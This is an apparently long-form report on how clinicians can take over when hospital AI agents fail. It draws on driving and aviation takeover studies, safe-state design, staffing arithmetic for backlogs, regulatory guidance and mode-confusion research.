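*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all done in simulators. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal or none. They were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Holding a phone or another device slowed them down, as did any task that took their eyes off the road. Age had no consistent effect.

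The average response time across those studies was 2.72 seconds, according to a newer review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most people respond fairly quickly but a few take much longer, so a time budget based on the average is too short for the slow ones.

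Liang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which heavy traffic slowed drivers' takeovers more than a phone conversation did. Young drivers who weren't on the phone took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. How much a person has to take in after looking up seems to matter at least as much as what she was doing before.

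People also adjust to the time they have. Zhang and colleagues report these averages from an earlier review of 25 studies by Eriksson and Stanton:

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Share of the budget used |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 38% |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 51% |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 45% |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 43% |

A fast takeover can therefore be a poor one. Liang and colleagues found that drivers given very little time to take over respond quickly but tend to overreact, and that drivers generally drive more steadily when they have more time. Beyond a certain point, extra time stops helping. A driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

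Takeover times from simulators don't translate directly even to real cars. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which averaged about 1.14 seconds, less than half the simulator figure. The people in those cars may have been faster because they were expecting trouble.

Driver and clinical takeover times also end at different points. Liang and colleagues stop the clock at the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its range. That input could be a mistake. A clinical takeover time runs until the first correct action, so it would be longer even if clinicians reacted as fast as drivers.

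### Acting before understanding

According to research that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers take about the same time to get their hands back on the wheel in any situation, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. Deciding how to steer takes longer, and the time varies much more. A person can be physically ready before they understand what is happening, and an alarm adds pressure to act immediately.

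The loss of Air France Flight 447 shows how badly a takeover from automation can go. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its final report (2012). On June 1, 2009, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, most likely because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

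The copilots noticed at once. About a second later, one of them said that he had the controls and began to pull the nose up. The crew didn't use their procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was essentially to hold a set pitch and engine thrust. The plane climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the copilot mostly kept pulling it up.

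When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the plane was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. The stall warning stopped a few seconds later because, at very low speeds, the computers treated the readings that trigger it as invalid. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action appeared to be a mistake. The airspeed readings had been unreliable for only about a minute. The crew never recognized the stall, and everyone on board died when the plane hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

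The copilot first responded in about a second, which is excellent by the standards of the driving studies. But he acted before he knew what was wrong, and neither he nor his colleague worked it out afterwards. The BEA noted that the copilots had not trained for manual flying or the unreliable airspeed procedure at high altitude. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so the accident doesn't show what pilots usually do, but it does show that noticing a problem quickly isn't enough to take over safely.

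Bainbridge had suggested a way to deal with this gap. When there is no time to think, operators can start with a response they have practiced until it is automatic, provided it is safe for every likely kind of failure. This gives them time to work out what has happened. Bainbridge thought a plant should shut down automatically if it can do so cheaply and safely. Where a failure develops within seconds, she wanted the system itself to respond reliably, because no person would be fast enough.

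Many clinical tasks can wait a few minutes while someone thinks. For those that can't, staff might practice an immediate response, such as transferring a caller with chest pain straight to a nurse and looking for the agent's notes afterward. A hospital has to decide in advance how much time each task allows.

### Whether clinicians lose their skills

A clinician who understands the situation may still be out of practice. The most direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopies done without AI by doctors who are used to its help. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

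*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centers in Poland that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used the AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

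| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after the tool arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after the tool arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. If the doctors really had become worse at finding adenomas, an AI outage would leave patients with poorer examinations than if the hospital had never bought the AI.

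But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra work may have left doctors tired or rushed. The last row of the table is another reason for doubt, because it shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier. Lost skill might explain part of that, but so might a heavier workload or a group of patients with fewer adenomas.

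Three months is also a short time for someone to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching less actively because they were used to the software pointing things out. In an outage, a doctor who knows the AI is off might be able to correct a habit within a day, while a lost skill would need retraining. The Polish comparison doesn't show whether the doctors had lost skill or changed their habits. It is a reason to check how staff perform without AI, but not proof that AI makes doctors worse.

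Other writers on clinical AI warn of the danger but add little evidence. In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, a viewpoint article with no new data, Pan, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that doctors who leave complicated diagnostic reasoning to AI may lose the ability to do it themselves, and then be more vulnerable when a model fails. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) compares clinicians who supervise AI with the airline pilots of the 1970s and 1980s, who went from flying by hand to monitoring autopilots. Those pilots missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost manual skills, and the aviation industry responded with redesign and training.

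Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. She thought that operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they get so few chances to practice. She also worried that the next generation of operators would lack the experience of those in her day, who had learned to run their plants by hand before the automation arrived. A nurse who has made hundreds of follow-up calls can probably go back to making them, but one who joined the ward after the agent took over the calls would have to learn the task during the outage.

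### From seconds in a car to hours on a ward

As of 2026, researchers do not seem to have published any simulation in which clinicians lose AI support partway through a task, so nobody knows how long a clinical takeover normally takes or how often it goes wrong. Takeover times from driving studies are no substitute, because they come from people who are already in the driver's seat, have one vehicle to control and usually get a clear request to take over.

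A clinician may have none of these advantages. The failed agent may be unable to send a request, and the person who should take over may be in another room. For agents that work in the background, noticing the failure could easily take longer than the other two steps combined, as it did in the bed 12 example. Hospitals can shorten that step mainly through monitoring and alarms.

Understanding the situation also takes longer, because an agent may have been handling many patients. Suppose a nurse inherits ten patients and needs six minutes to read up on each one. She finishes after an hour, and if she works in alphabetical order, she might reach the most urgent patient last. She therefore has to decide whom to read about first, a choice that a driver taking over one car doesn't face.

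Clinicians on a ward often have more time to take over than drivers or pilots do. Bainbridge's operators wanted 15 to 30 minutes to get to know a process before they took charge of it, and a nurse can often take that long over a routine follow-up call or a discharge message. Much of the danger in driving and flying comes from having to act before understanding the situation. A hospital could therefore handle many takeovers calmly if it separated the few urgent tasks from the rest.

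Takeover times from driving studies don't apply on a ward, but some of the other findings probably do. The most useful is that people vary widely in how quickly they take over. A hospital that tests a takeover with one well-prepared nurse on a quiet afternoon will get a time that is too short for a busy night. Its plans should allow for the slowest staff it can reasonably expect, including someone who is caring for another patient when the alert arrives.

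The benefit of experience also seems likely to carry over to clinicians. In the driving studies, people took over faster after doing it just once, which is encouraging for hospitals that run drills. But those drivers repeated a similar task within the same session, and it's unclear how much a nurse would remember from a drill six months earlier.

A driver's takeover lasts seconds, but a ward may have to do the agent's work for days. In the Swedish EHR breakdown, the rural emergency department avoided delays for four days, but its staff had to work harder. A nurse who takes over an agent's tasks at the start of a night shift still has all her own patients to look after. She may take over perfectly at 10 p.m. and still miss a call at 4 a.m., when she is tired and her list of tasks has grown.

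## Deciding in advance how each function fails and who takes over

Whether that nurse copes at 4 a.m. depends largely on decisions the hospital made months earlier, such as how many patients it assigned to the agent and who else would come to help. Staff have little time during an outage to work out which tasks can wait, so a hospital can decide this in advance for each AI function and record it in a table.

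### The function table

*Organizational Responsibilities* (2025), a SAFER guide from ONC, the US government's health IT office, recommends that hospitals assess error-prone processes before a new system goes live. One method is a failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways each step could fail, works out how each failure would affect patients, and decides which failures to address first. ONC's examples are ordering blood and chemotherapy, but a hospital can analyze its AI in the same way.

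The table below covers a sepsis alert, a note-drafting tool and an agent that monitors heart failure patients at home. The times are invented, and a hospital's clinicians would have to set the real ones.

| Function | Clinical purpose | Longest tolerable interruption | Safe state | Who takes over | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Warn nurses of possible sepsis early | 1 hour | Revert to a fixed rule based on vital signs | Charge nurse on each ward | Patient list, latest vital signs, unanswered alerts |
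| Note-drafting tool | Draft the note of a visit | Until the end of the shift | Stop, and keep the partial draft marked as incomplete | The clinician who saw the patient | Visits without a signed note, any recording or partial draft |
| Heart failure agent, worsening symptoms | Get patients who are deteriorating to a nurse | 2 hours | Stop, and send patients a number to call | Heart failure nurse on duty, then the on-call cardiology team | Phone numbers, symptoms, recent weights, medicines, what the agent has told the patient |
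| Heart failure agent, routine check-ins | Collect daily weights and symptoms | 24 hours | Finish the current message, then stop | Heart failure clinic's day nurse | Who has reported today and who has not |

The heart failure agent has two rows because its tasks differ in urgency. A missed check-in can usually wait a day, but a patient who has just reported that she can't breathe lying down needs help sooner. With a single row, the hospital would either rush every task or leave urgent patients waiting.

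The longest tolerable interruption is how long a function can be unavailable before a patient comes to harm that a takeover would have prevented. It should reflect the most urgent case the function handles, and it depends on the other safeguards in place. An hour without the sepsis alert may be acceptable on a ward where nurses still take vital signs regularly, but it may be too long if the hospital cut back on those checks after buying the alert. Duke-Margolis, Duke University's health policy institute, notes that the usual definition of a patient safety event includes omissions that could cause harm (2026). By that definition, a missed follow-up call can be a safety event even if the patient is unharmed.

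The table lists roles rather than people, because any one person will sometimes be away. Somebody has to fill each role whenever the function runs, and urgent functions need a backup role too. Whoever takes over needs the legal authority to do the work. ONC marks as required written policies on delegating tasks such as order entry, and these policies should match what each profession's license allows. If the agent was preparing lab orders for a doctor to sign, a nurse who takes over may be able to prepare them too, but the table still has to assign the signing to a doctor.

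Each row also needs checking against the different kinds of outage. A fixed sepsis rule that runs inside the EHR still works when only the AI is down, but not when the EHR fails, so the charge nurse also needs a version she can work out on paper.

### Choosing a safe state

Some time always passes between a failure and a takeover, and the safe state determines what happens to patients in the meantime. Each of the four common safe states is dangerous for some functions.

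| Safe state | Suitable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing bad happens if the work pauses, as with a draft note | The patient needs continuous treatment, or thinks someone is still watching |
| Hold the last setting | The patient's needs change slowly and the last setting was right | The patient's condition changes, or the fault had already produced a wrong setting |
| Finish the current step | A half-finished step would be worse than a finished one | The software is failing because its data or output is wrong |
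| Revert to a fixed rule | A simple rule catches most of the urgent cases | The rule has no current data, or produces more alerts than staff can answer |

Stopping can mislead patients, even though it is the obvious default. A heart failure patient who sends in her weight every morning and gets no reply may assume her weight was fine. An agent that stops should tell patients it has stopped and give them a phone number to call.

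Patients can also learn in advance when to bypass the software. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* describes a planned trial with people who have had a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. Under the trial's plan, nothing depends on the AI in an emergency. The researchers tell patients with chest pain, fainting or severe shortness of breath to contact their doctor, go to the nearest emergency department or call the emergency line. That instruction works even if nobody has noticed an outage, but it depends on patients recognizing the danger, which is harder when they get worse slowly.

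Holding the last setting makes most sense for machines. If a pump was giving a blood pressure drug at the right rate at 3:00, that rate is probably still right at 3:05, but it may not be at 4:00. If a loose sensor had caused the pump to raise the dose, holding the setting would keep the dose too high. Agents can also hold settings, such as a daily reminder to take a water tablet, but if a doctor cancels the tablet during the outage, the reminders might continue.

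Letting an agent finish its current step prevents some tasks from being left half done. For example, an agent moving an appointment may have canceled the old one but not yet booked the new one, so designers should treat both actions as a single step. But if a hospital is switching an agent off because it has been giving bad advice, the agent should stop without finishing its current step.

For the heart failure agent, a fixed rule could flag every patient whose weight has risen by more than 2 kilograms in three days. The rule is easy to understand and check, but it would miss a patient who is short of breath but hasn't gained weight. It would also flag some patients who are well, so the nurses would need time for the extra calls.

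A program that has crashed can't put itself into any of these states. One solution is a small separate program that watches the agent and sends the message to patients if the agent stops responding. Another is to make unfinished work expire, so that a lab order the agent prepared lapses after an hour unless someone confirms it. Expiry depends on less software, but a patient might need an order that lapses unnoticed, so it suits work that is more dangerous to do wrongly than to miss.

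### How medical devices and cars fall back

Engineers already have rules for some machines that act on their own. A physiologic closed-loop device measures something in the body and adjusts treatment in response, as an automatic insulin pump does with blood glucose. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) defines fallback mode as the state the device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. The definition comes from IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for these devices. FDA recommends that manufacturers follow the standard's development procedures or an equivalent method.

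The safest fallback depends on the patient, the setting and how the staff work, so FDA does not pick one for all devices. For example, an anesthesia machine can sound an alarm so that the anesthetist beside it takes over, but an insulin pump at home may fail when everyone is asleep. FDA also wants manufacturers to consider who will use the device, how closely clinicians will supervise the patient, and how much users may lose track of what is going on.

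When an automated mode ends, the device should give the user what FDA calls exit criteria, which include information about the patient, the device and the treatment delivered so far. A clinician taking over from an AI agent needs much the same information.

Under UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping, a car that needs the driver to take over issues a request called a transition demand and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which slows it to a stop. This normally starts no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, although a severe failure can trigger it immediately. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed 25.7 seconds to take over, so it makes sense that the car doesn't depend on a human response. The manoeuvre is called minimum-risk rather than safe because a stopped car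 can still cause a crash.

Hospitals could copy both designs. Before a planned shutdown, an agent can send a nurse a request to take over, and the agent can keep working until she accepts. After a crash, a separate program has to start the safe state and alert the nurse.

Neither design covers every AI failure. FDA's fallback mode begins when the device detects a fault, but a language model may not detect a fault when it gives a fluent wrong answer. FDA's guidance is also nonbinding and includes no specific advice on machine learning. When an agent fails, it may leave hundreds of people waiting at once, whereas a closed-loop device treats only one patient.

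### The time budget

A safe state only buys time, so the hospital also has to check that a takeover can happen soon enough. The sum is:

detection + notification + orientation + action < longest tolerable interruption

Detection lasts until a person or system registers the failure. Notification lasts until the right person has accepted the alert. Orientation lasts until that person knows which patients need what, and action is the work of providing it.

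The table below works this out for patients with worsening symptoms, who have 2 hours in the function table. It assumes that the agent has 24 urgent patients and that four nurses share them equally. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Arrangement | Longest expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A separate program checks the agent every 5 minutes and raises an alarm after two missed checks | 10 min |
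| Notification | The alarm pages the nurses, then a backup, and each has 10 minutes to accept | 20 min |
| Orientation | The nurses read the handoff record and divide up the urgent patients | 15 min |
| Action | Each nurse phones six patients, at 6 minutes each | 36 min |
| Total | | 81 min |

The total leaves 39 minutes to spare. It is longer than the takeover time because it runs until the nurses have dealt with the last urgent patient. The first correct action might come after 46 minutes, but the last patient on the list would still be waiting. The stages use long times instead of averages, to allow for slow nights.

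Detection is the easiest stage to get badly wrong. Without the separate program, the nurses might not notice the failure until the end of an 8-hour shift, and nobody would have opened the patient list until 6 hours after the hospital's 2-hour limit. The heart procedure trial has no automatic escalation to clinicians, and its staff review the system's logs once a day, so a dangerous message could wait almost 24 hours. Daily review may be acceptable for a health education tool whose users know not to rely on it in an emergency, but it would be useless for the urgent row in the function table.

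If the total is too long, the hospital can try to speed up the slowest stage or make the interruption easier to tolerate. For example, it can send patients an automatic message with a phone number, so that those who are getting worse can reach a nurse without waiting for her to find them. Neither will be enough for functions whose failure would cause harm within seconds. Their backup has to be automatic, as Bainbridge argued for industrial plants. If no such backup exists, the hospital shouldn't give the function to an agent.

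### When the backlog never clears

The urgent patients are only part of the work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the same agent has 240 open threads when it fails, where a thread is everything in progress for one patient. Four nurses take over, and each thread takes 6 minutes.

One nurse can handle 10 threads an hour, so four can handle 40 and would finish all 240 in 6 hours if no new work arrived. But patients keep sending in weights and symptoms. If that adds 20 threads an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 20 an hour and takes 12 hours to clear. In that time the nurses handle 480 threads, half of which started after the agent failed.

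In general, if *B* is the number of open threads, *n* the number of nurses, *m* the minutes per thread and *a* the number of new threads per hour, then

hours to clear = *B* ÷ (60*n*/*m* − *a*)

The part in brackets is the number of threads the nurses can handle in an hour minus the number that arrive. If it is zero, the backlog stays the same size until the outage ends. If it is negative, the backlog grows. The nurses catch up only if it is positive, which requires *n* to be greater than *am*/60. In this example, that means more than two nurses.

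| Nurses | Threads handled per hour | Hours to clear 240, with 20 new ones an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | Never |
| 3 | 30 | 24 |
| 4 | 40 | 12 |
| 5 | 50 | 8 |
| 6 | 60 | 6 |

Small changes make a large difference near the limit. Losing one of the four nurses doubles the time to clear the backlog from 12 hours to 24, and losing another means it never clears. Four nurses who can spare only half their time do the work of two, so they never clear it either. Plans probably fail this way most often, because the ward nurse who takes over from an agent still has her own patients.

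The estimate of 6 minutes per thread may also be too low, because a nurse who doesn't know the patient has to read before she calls. At 9 minutes per thread, four nurses would need 36 hours, and at 12 minutes they would never finish.

A late start delays the finish by more than the wait itself. If nobody begins work for 2 hours, another 40 threads arrive, and the nurses need 14 hours instead of 12 to clear all 280, so they finish 16 hours after the failure. The formula also uses a constant rate for new work, but many heart failure patients weigh themselves in the morning, so a backlog that shrinks overnight may start growing again at 8 a.m.

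### Triage and limits on the agent's workload

A 12-hour wait is acceptable for many of the 240 threads, provided the nurses deal with the urgent ones first. In the time budget, four nurses reached all 24 urgent patients within 81 minutes of the failure. Without triage, some of those patients could have waited most of the 12 hours.

To sort the patients quickly, the nurses need urgency labels that the agent saved before it failed. Without these labels, they have to look at each thread. At one minute per thread, four nurses would take an hour to sort 240 threads. With 30 minutes for detection and notification and 36 for the calls, they would reach the last urgent patient after 126 minutes, just over the 2-hour limit. Saved labels may be wrong or out of date, so the nurses still have to scan the rest of the list for obvious mistakes, and someone has to look at new messages as they come in.

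As part of triage, the hospital could also stop enrolling new patients during an outage and skip check-ins for patients who have been stable for months. If that cut new threads from 20 to 10 an hour, the four nurses would clear the backlog in 8 hours instead of 12. The hospital and its heart specialists should decide before an outage which check-ins to skip, so that a tired nurse doesn't have to decide alone at night.

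The hospital can use the same arithmetic to limit how many patients an agent takes on. If it wants four nurses to clear the backlog within an 8-hour shift, and 20 new threads arrive each hour, the agent can have at most 8 × (40 − 20) = 160 open threads. With 240 open threads, the hospital needs a fifth nurse. A smaller program would also produce fewer new threads. If they fell in proportion to the backlog, the limit would be 192 open threads, with 16 new ones arriving each hour.

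The number of urgent patients the agent holds needs its own limit. In the time budget, detection, notification and orientation take 45 minutes, which leaves 75 minutes for calls, enough for one nurse to make 12. If only one nurse is on duty at night, the agent should never hold more than 12 urgent patients. It can't turn sick people away to stay under the limit, so it should pass urgent patients to a nurse as soon as it identifies them. Few will then be in its care when it fails.

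Managers can reasonably object to caps based on nurse numbers, because hospitals buy agents to follow more patients than the nurses can, and a cap reduces how many they follow. The objection is strong for routine work, since a stable patient may come to no harm from two days without a check-in. Capping only the work that can't wait protects the patients most at risk, and agents can still follow most of the patients they would without a cap.

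All these limits are set for an outage that affects only the AI, when nurses are available. To prepare for a ransomware attack, a hospital could set a lower cap or arrange help from another hospital, though nearby hospitals may be overloaded too.

### What guidance and the law require

In *Recommendations to ensure safety of AI in real-world clinical care*, Sittig and Singh (2025) advised healthcare organizations to keep a detailed inventory of their AI systems and to have procedures for turning off a malfunctioning system and returning smoothly to manual work, according to UTHealth Houston's *New guidance for ensuring AI safety in clinical care published in JAMA*.

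The SAFER guides, which have Sittig and Singh among their three primary authors, make similar recommendations in more detail. The main recommendation on AI, in ONC's *High Priority Practices* (2025), is that hospitals must have a policy and procedure for managing work that depends on AI when the AI is unavailable, just as they prepare for EHR downtime. They must also give everyone in the IT department written instructions and the authority to turn an AI system off at any hour.

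That authority makes it possible to stop a dangerous system quickly. But an IT worker who switches off the heart failure agent at 3 a.m. also leaves 240 threads unattended, and may not know it. The instructions should therefore include paging whoever takes over. ONC separately recommends naming a few leaders, such as the chief nursing officer, who can approve urgent safety changes to the EHR. A hospital could let IT staff stop an agent immediately and have one of these leaders decide whether to restart it.

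The guide also recommends that a person review, approve and take responsibility for AI-generated recommendations before they go to patients. An agent that follows this rule can still ask a patient for her weight, but it can't tell her to take an extra tablet without approval. The nurse who approved the advice would already know something about the patient, which would make a takeover easier, but the hospital would lose some of the time the agent was meant to save.

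ONC recommends an inventory that lists each AI system's version, purpose and responsible staff, among other details. ONC doesn't specify how fast a takeover should be or how many staff it needs. Hospitals that keep such an inventory could add columns for the longest tolerable interruption, the safe state and the role that takes over.

The guides are a self-assessment tool, not a legal standard, even though they use the word "must". ONC rates the strength of the AI recommendation as medium and advises small organizations to wait for better evidence. According to *SAFER Guides*, the AI recommendation is new in the latest revision, but the measures in Medicare's programs still use the 2016 versions.

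The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates legal duties for high-risk AI systems. Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets people intervene or halt the system in a safe state, for example with a stop button. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Article 26 requires organizations that use the AI, which would include hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, those people need the authority and the technical means to deactivate the system.

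Under Article 26, a hospital must also suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it may pose a risk to health or safety, so the law could oblige a hospital to cause its own outage. But these articles focus on whether people can stop the AI. They set no staffing level for the work that remains afterward, so a hospital could be able to stop a system and still have nobody to phone the patients.

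None of the three articles applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the later date probably matters more for clinical AI.

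Some hospital software may never be covered. AI in a product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component, but the new regulation narrows that definition to exclude AI that only assists users or makes a service more efficient. A note-drafting tool might therefore fall outside the rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that AI still qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health. The European Commission can also limit duties under the Act where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection.

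Systems already in use before these dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include some publicly run hospitals, have to comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. Suppliers often replace an agent's underlying model, so whether the rules apply to an agent that a private hospital buys in 2026 may depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

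## Detecting the outage and preventing mode confusion

The time budget for the heart failure agent allows 10 minutes to detect an outage, assuming a separate program checks the agent every 5 minutes. Without such a program, someone has to notice the failure. Clinicians may see nothing unusual and carry on, or they may realize that something has failed but misjudge which parts still work.

### Mode confusion and ignorance

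Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode a machine is in. It can cause errors because many machines respond differently to the same input depending on their mode. For example, an infusion pump might treat the number 5 as milliliters per hour in one mode and as milligrams per hour in another. A nurse who enters 5 with the wrong mode in mind gives the wrong dose, even though the pump works and she knows how to use it.

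A clinician who acts on the belief that the AI is working when it is down makes a mode error. According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system whose response depends on the mode. With clinical AI, the error is often an omission. A nurse who believes the sepsis alert is on may skip a check she would have made had she known it was off.

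Mode confusion is a mistake about which state a system is in. A nurse who knows exactly what the sepsis tool does in every state can still make this mistake at 3 a.m., and needs a better display. A nurse who reads "backup rule in use" on the screen but doesn't know which patients the rule misses has a gap in knowledge instead, and needs training. Mode confusion is narrower than the loss of situation awareness described earlier, because it concerns the machine rather than the patient.

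### What pilots missed

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how airline pilots work with the flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing. The system has many modes and sometimes switches between them without a command from the pilot. In an earlier survey they cite, about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the Boeing 757 agreed that the automation still surprised them.

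Sarter and Woods first asked 887 pilots at one airline to describe times when the automation on the Boeing 737-300 had surprised them. The 135 who replied gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. For example, if a pilot set too high a rate of climb, the system would switch modes to protect the airspeed. Since only 15% of the pilots replied, the reports show what kinds of surprise occur but not how often.

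Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before takeoff, they asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed the automatic throttle still controls the thrust levers, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, the levers move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection. Three pilots understood what the automatic throttle was doing but didn't apply that knowledge, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. The researchers concluded that training has to include practice in realistic situations, because knowing facts about the system is not enough.

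Late in the flight, Sarter and Woods cut the glideslope signal, a radio beam that guides a plane down to the runway. The matching indicators disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display, but the delays weren't measured precisely. Sarter and Woods doubted that removing something from a screen is a good way to signal a fault. When a hospital tool fails by showing no alerts, users have even less to notice, because an empty alert list is often normal.

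Sarter and Woods blamed the pilots' difficulties on displays that didn't make the system's state clear and on gaps in the pilots' understanding of the modes. Each problem makes the other worse, since people learn little from experience if they can't see what the machine did. Sarter and Woods also cited similar findings from operating rooms, including a 1992 study by Moll van Charante and colleagues, which looked at physicians using automated intravenous controllers in heart surgery. As in the cockpit, users had trouble tracking the mode and tended to overestimate how well they understood the device. The devices also needed the most attention when the work was busiest.

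### Comparing the tool with the nurse's picture of it

The engineers Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a method for checking a machine's design for mode confusion before anyone uses it. The analyst first lists the machine's states and the events that move it from one to another, then lists the states and changes the user knows about from training and the display. This second list is the user's model. The analyst also notes which states the user has to tell apart to do the job, then steps through the same events in both models. The design is flawed if the machine can reach a state that calls for one action while the user's model is in a state that calls for another.

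The table below does this for the sepsis alert, which can be working, working on old data, replaced by a simpler model, or stopped.

| Actual state | Screen when no patient triggers an alert | Screen when a patient does | What the nurse should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | No alerts | New alert | Make the usual checks |
| Working on old data | No alerts | New alert, possibly out of date | Take fresh vital signs and disregard the empty list |
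| Replaced by a simpler model | No alerts | New alert | Check more often on patients the simpler model may miss |
| Stopped | No alerts | No new alert | Check every patient under the downtime procedures |

When the list is empty, all four states look the same. A new alert means the tool hasn't stopped, but it could still be in any of the other three states. An alert from before the failure may also still be on the screen, and a nurse who mistakes it for a new one will think the tool is running.

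Suppose the interface that sends patient data to the tool breaks at 2:10. The tool keeps running on old data, but nothing changes on the screen, so the nurse thinks it is still working normally. At 2:40 a patient's blood pressure drops. The tool's alert list is empty, so the nurse stays with another patient. If the nurse had known the data was old, they would already have been taking fresh readings.

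A label that names the current state would fix most of this, as long as it can't freeze along with the tool. If the server crashes while the screen shows "working", the word may stay there. The workstation should replace the label with "status unknown" if it receives no update for a minute or two. A timestamp such as "latest vital signs received 2:09" also helps, but a nurse has to compare it with a clock to notice the problem.

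Degani and Heymann's method also shows what a display can leave out. If nurses should respond the same way to two states in the full model, the screen doesn't need to distinguish them. Sarter and Woods recommended reducing the number of modes where possible, and a hospital could do that by making the tool stop whenever its data are more than 30 minutes old. Nurses would then have to learn three states instead of four, but they would lose some alerts that might have been right.

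A label can't help a nurse who has never heard of the state it names. The comparison would also reveal this problem, because the state would be missing from her mental model, and training would fix it.

### The thyroid alert that faded away

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert that suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. Amiodarone is a heart rhythm drug that can disturb the thyroid gland. In November 2009 the drug's internal code in the hospital's record system changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which still searched for code 40.

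Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, explain why the fault was hard to detect. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them. New patients had the new code, but they wouldn't have triggered the alert in their first year, so the fault had no effect for a year. After that, alerts slowly became rarer as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug.

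Wright discovered the problem by chance in February 2013, more than three years after the code change. He was demonstrating the record system, and the alert he picked as an example did not appear for several test patients. Staff fixed the alert the next day. The researchers estimated from its normal pattern that it should have fired 33,293 times during the malfunction. It fired 23,519 times, so an estimated 9,774 alerts, or 29%, did not fire. The number of patients affected was probably much smaller, because the alert could fire repeatedly for the same person.

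The team then graphed all 201 active alerts and found another failure. An alert for lead tests in two-year-olds had stopped for 850 days because someone had added conditions about sex and smoking to its rule, apparently by accident. The similar alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working, which may have made the gap harder to notice.

Users were much quicker to report alerts that shouldn't have appeared. After a software upgrade, the system made many errors, including suggesting a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy, and users complained immediately. In another case, after the hospital restarted a server, an outside drug classification service began to report that no drug was in the same class as aspirin. Doctors then got reminders to prescribe drugs in that class to heart patients who were already taking them. The doctors complained almost at once, but the fault lasted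 19 days because the technical teams couldn't find the cause.

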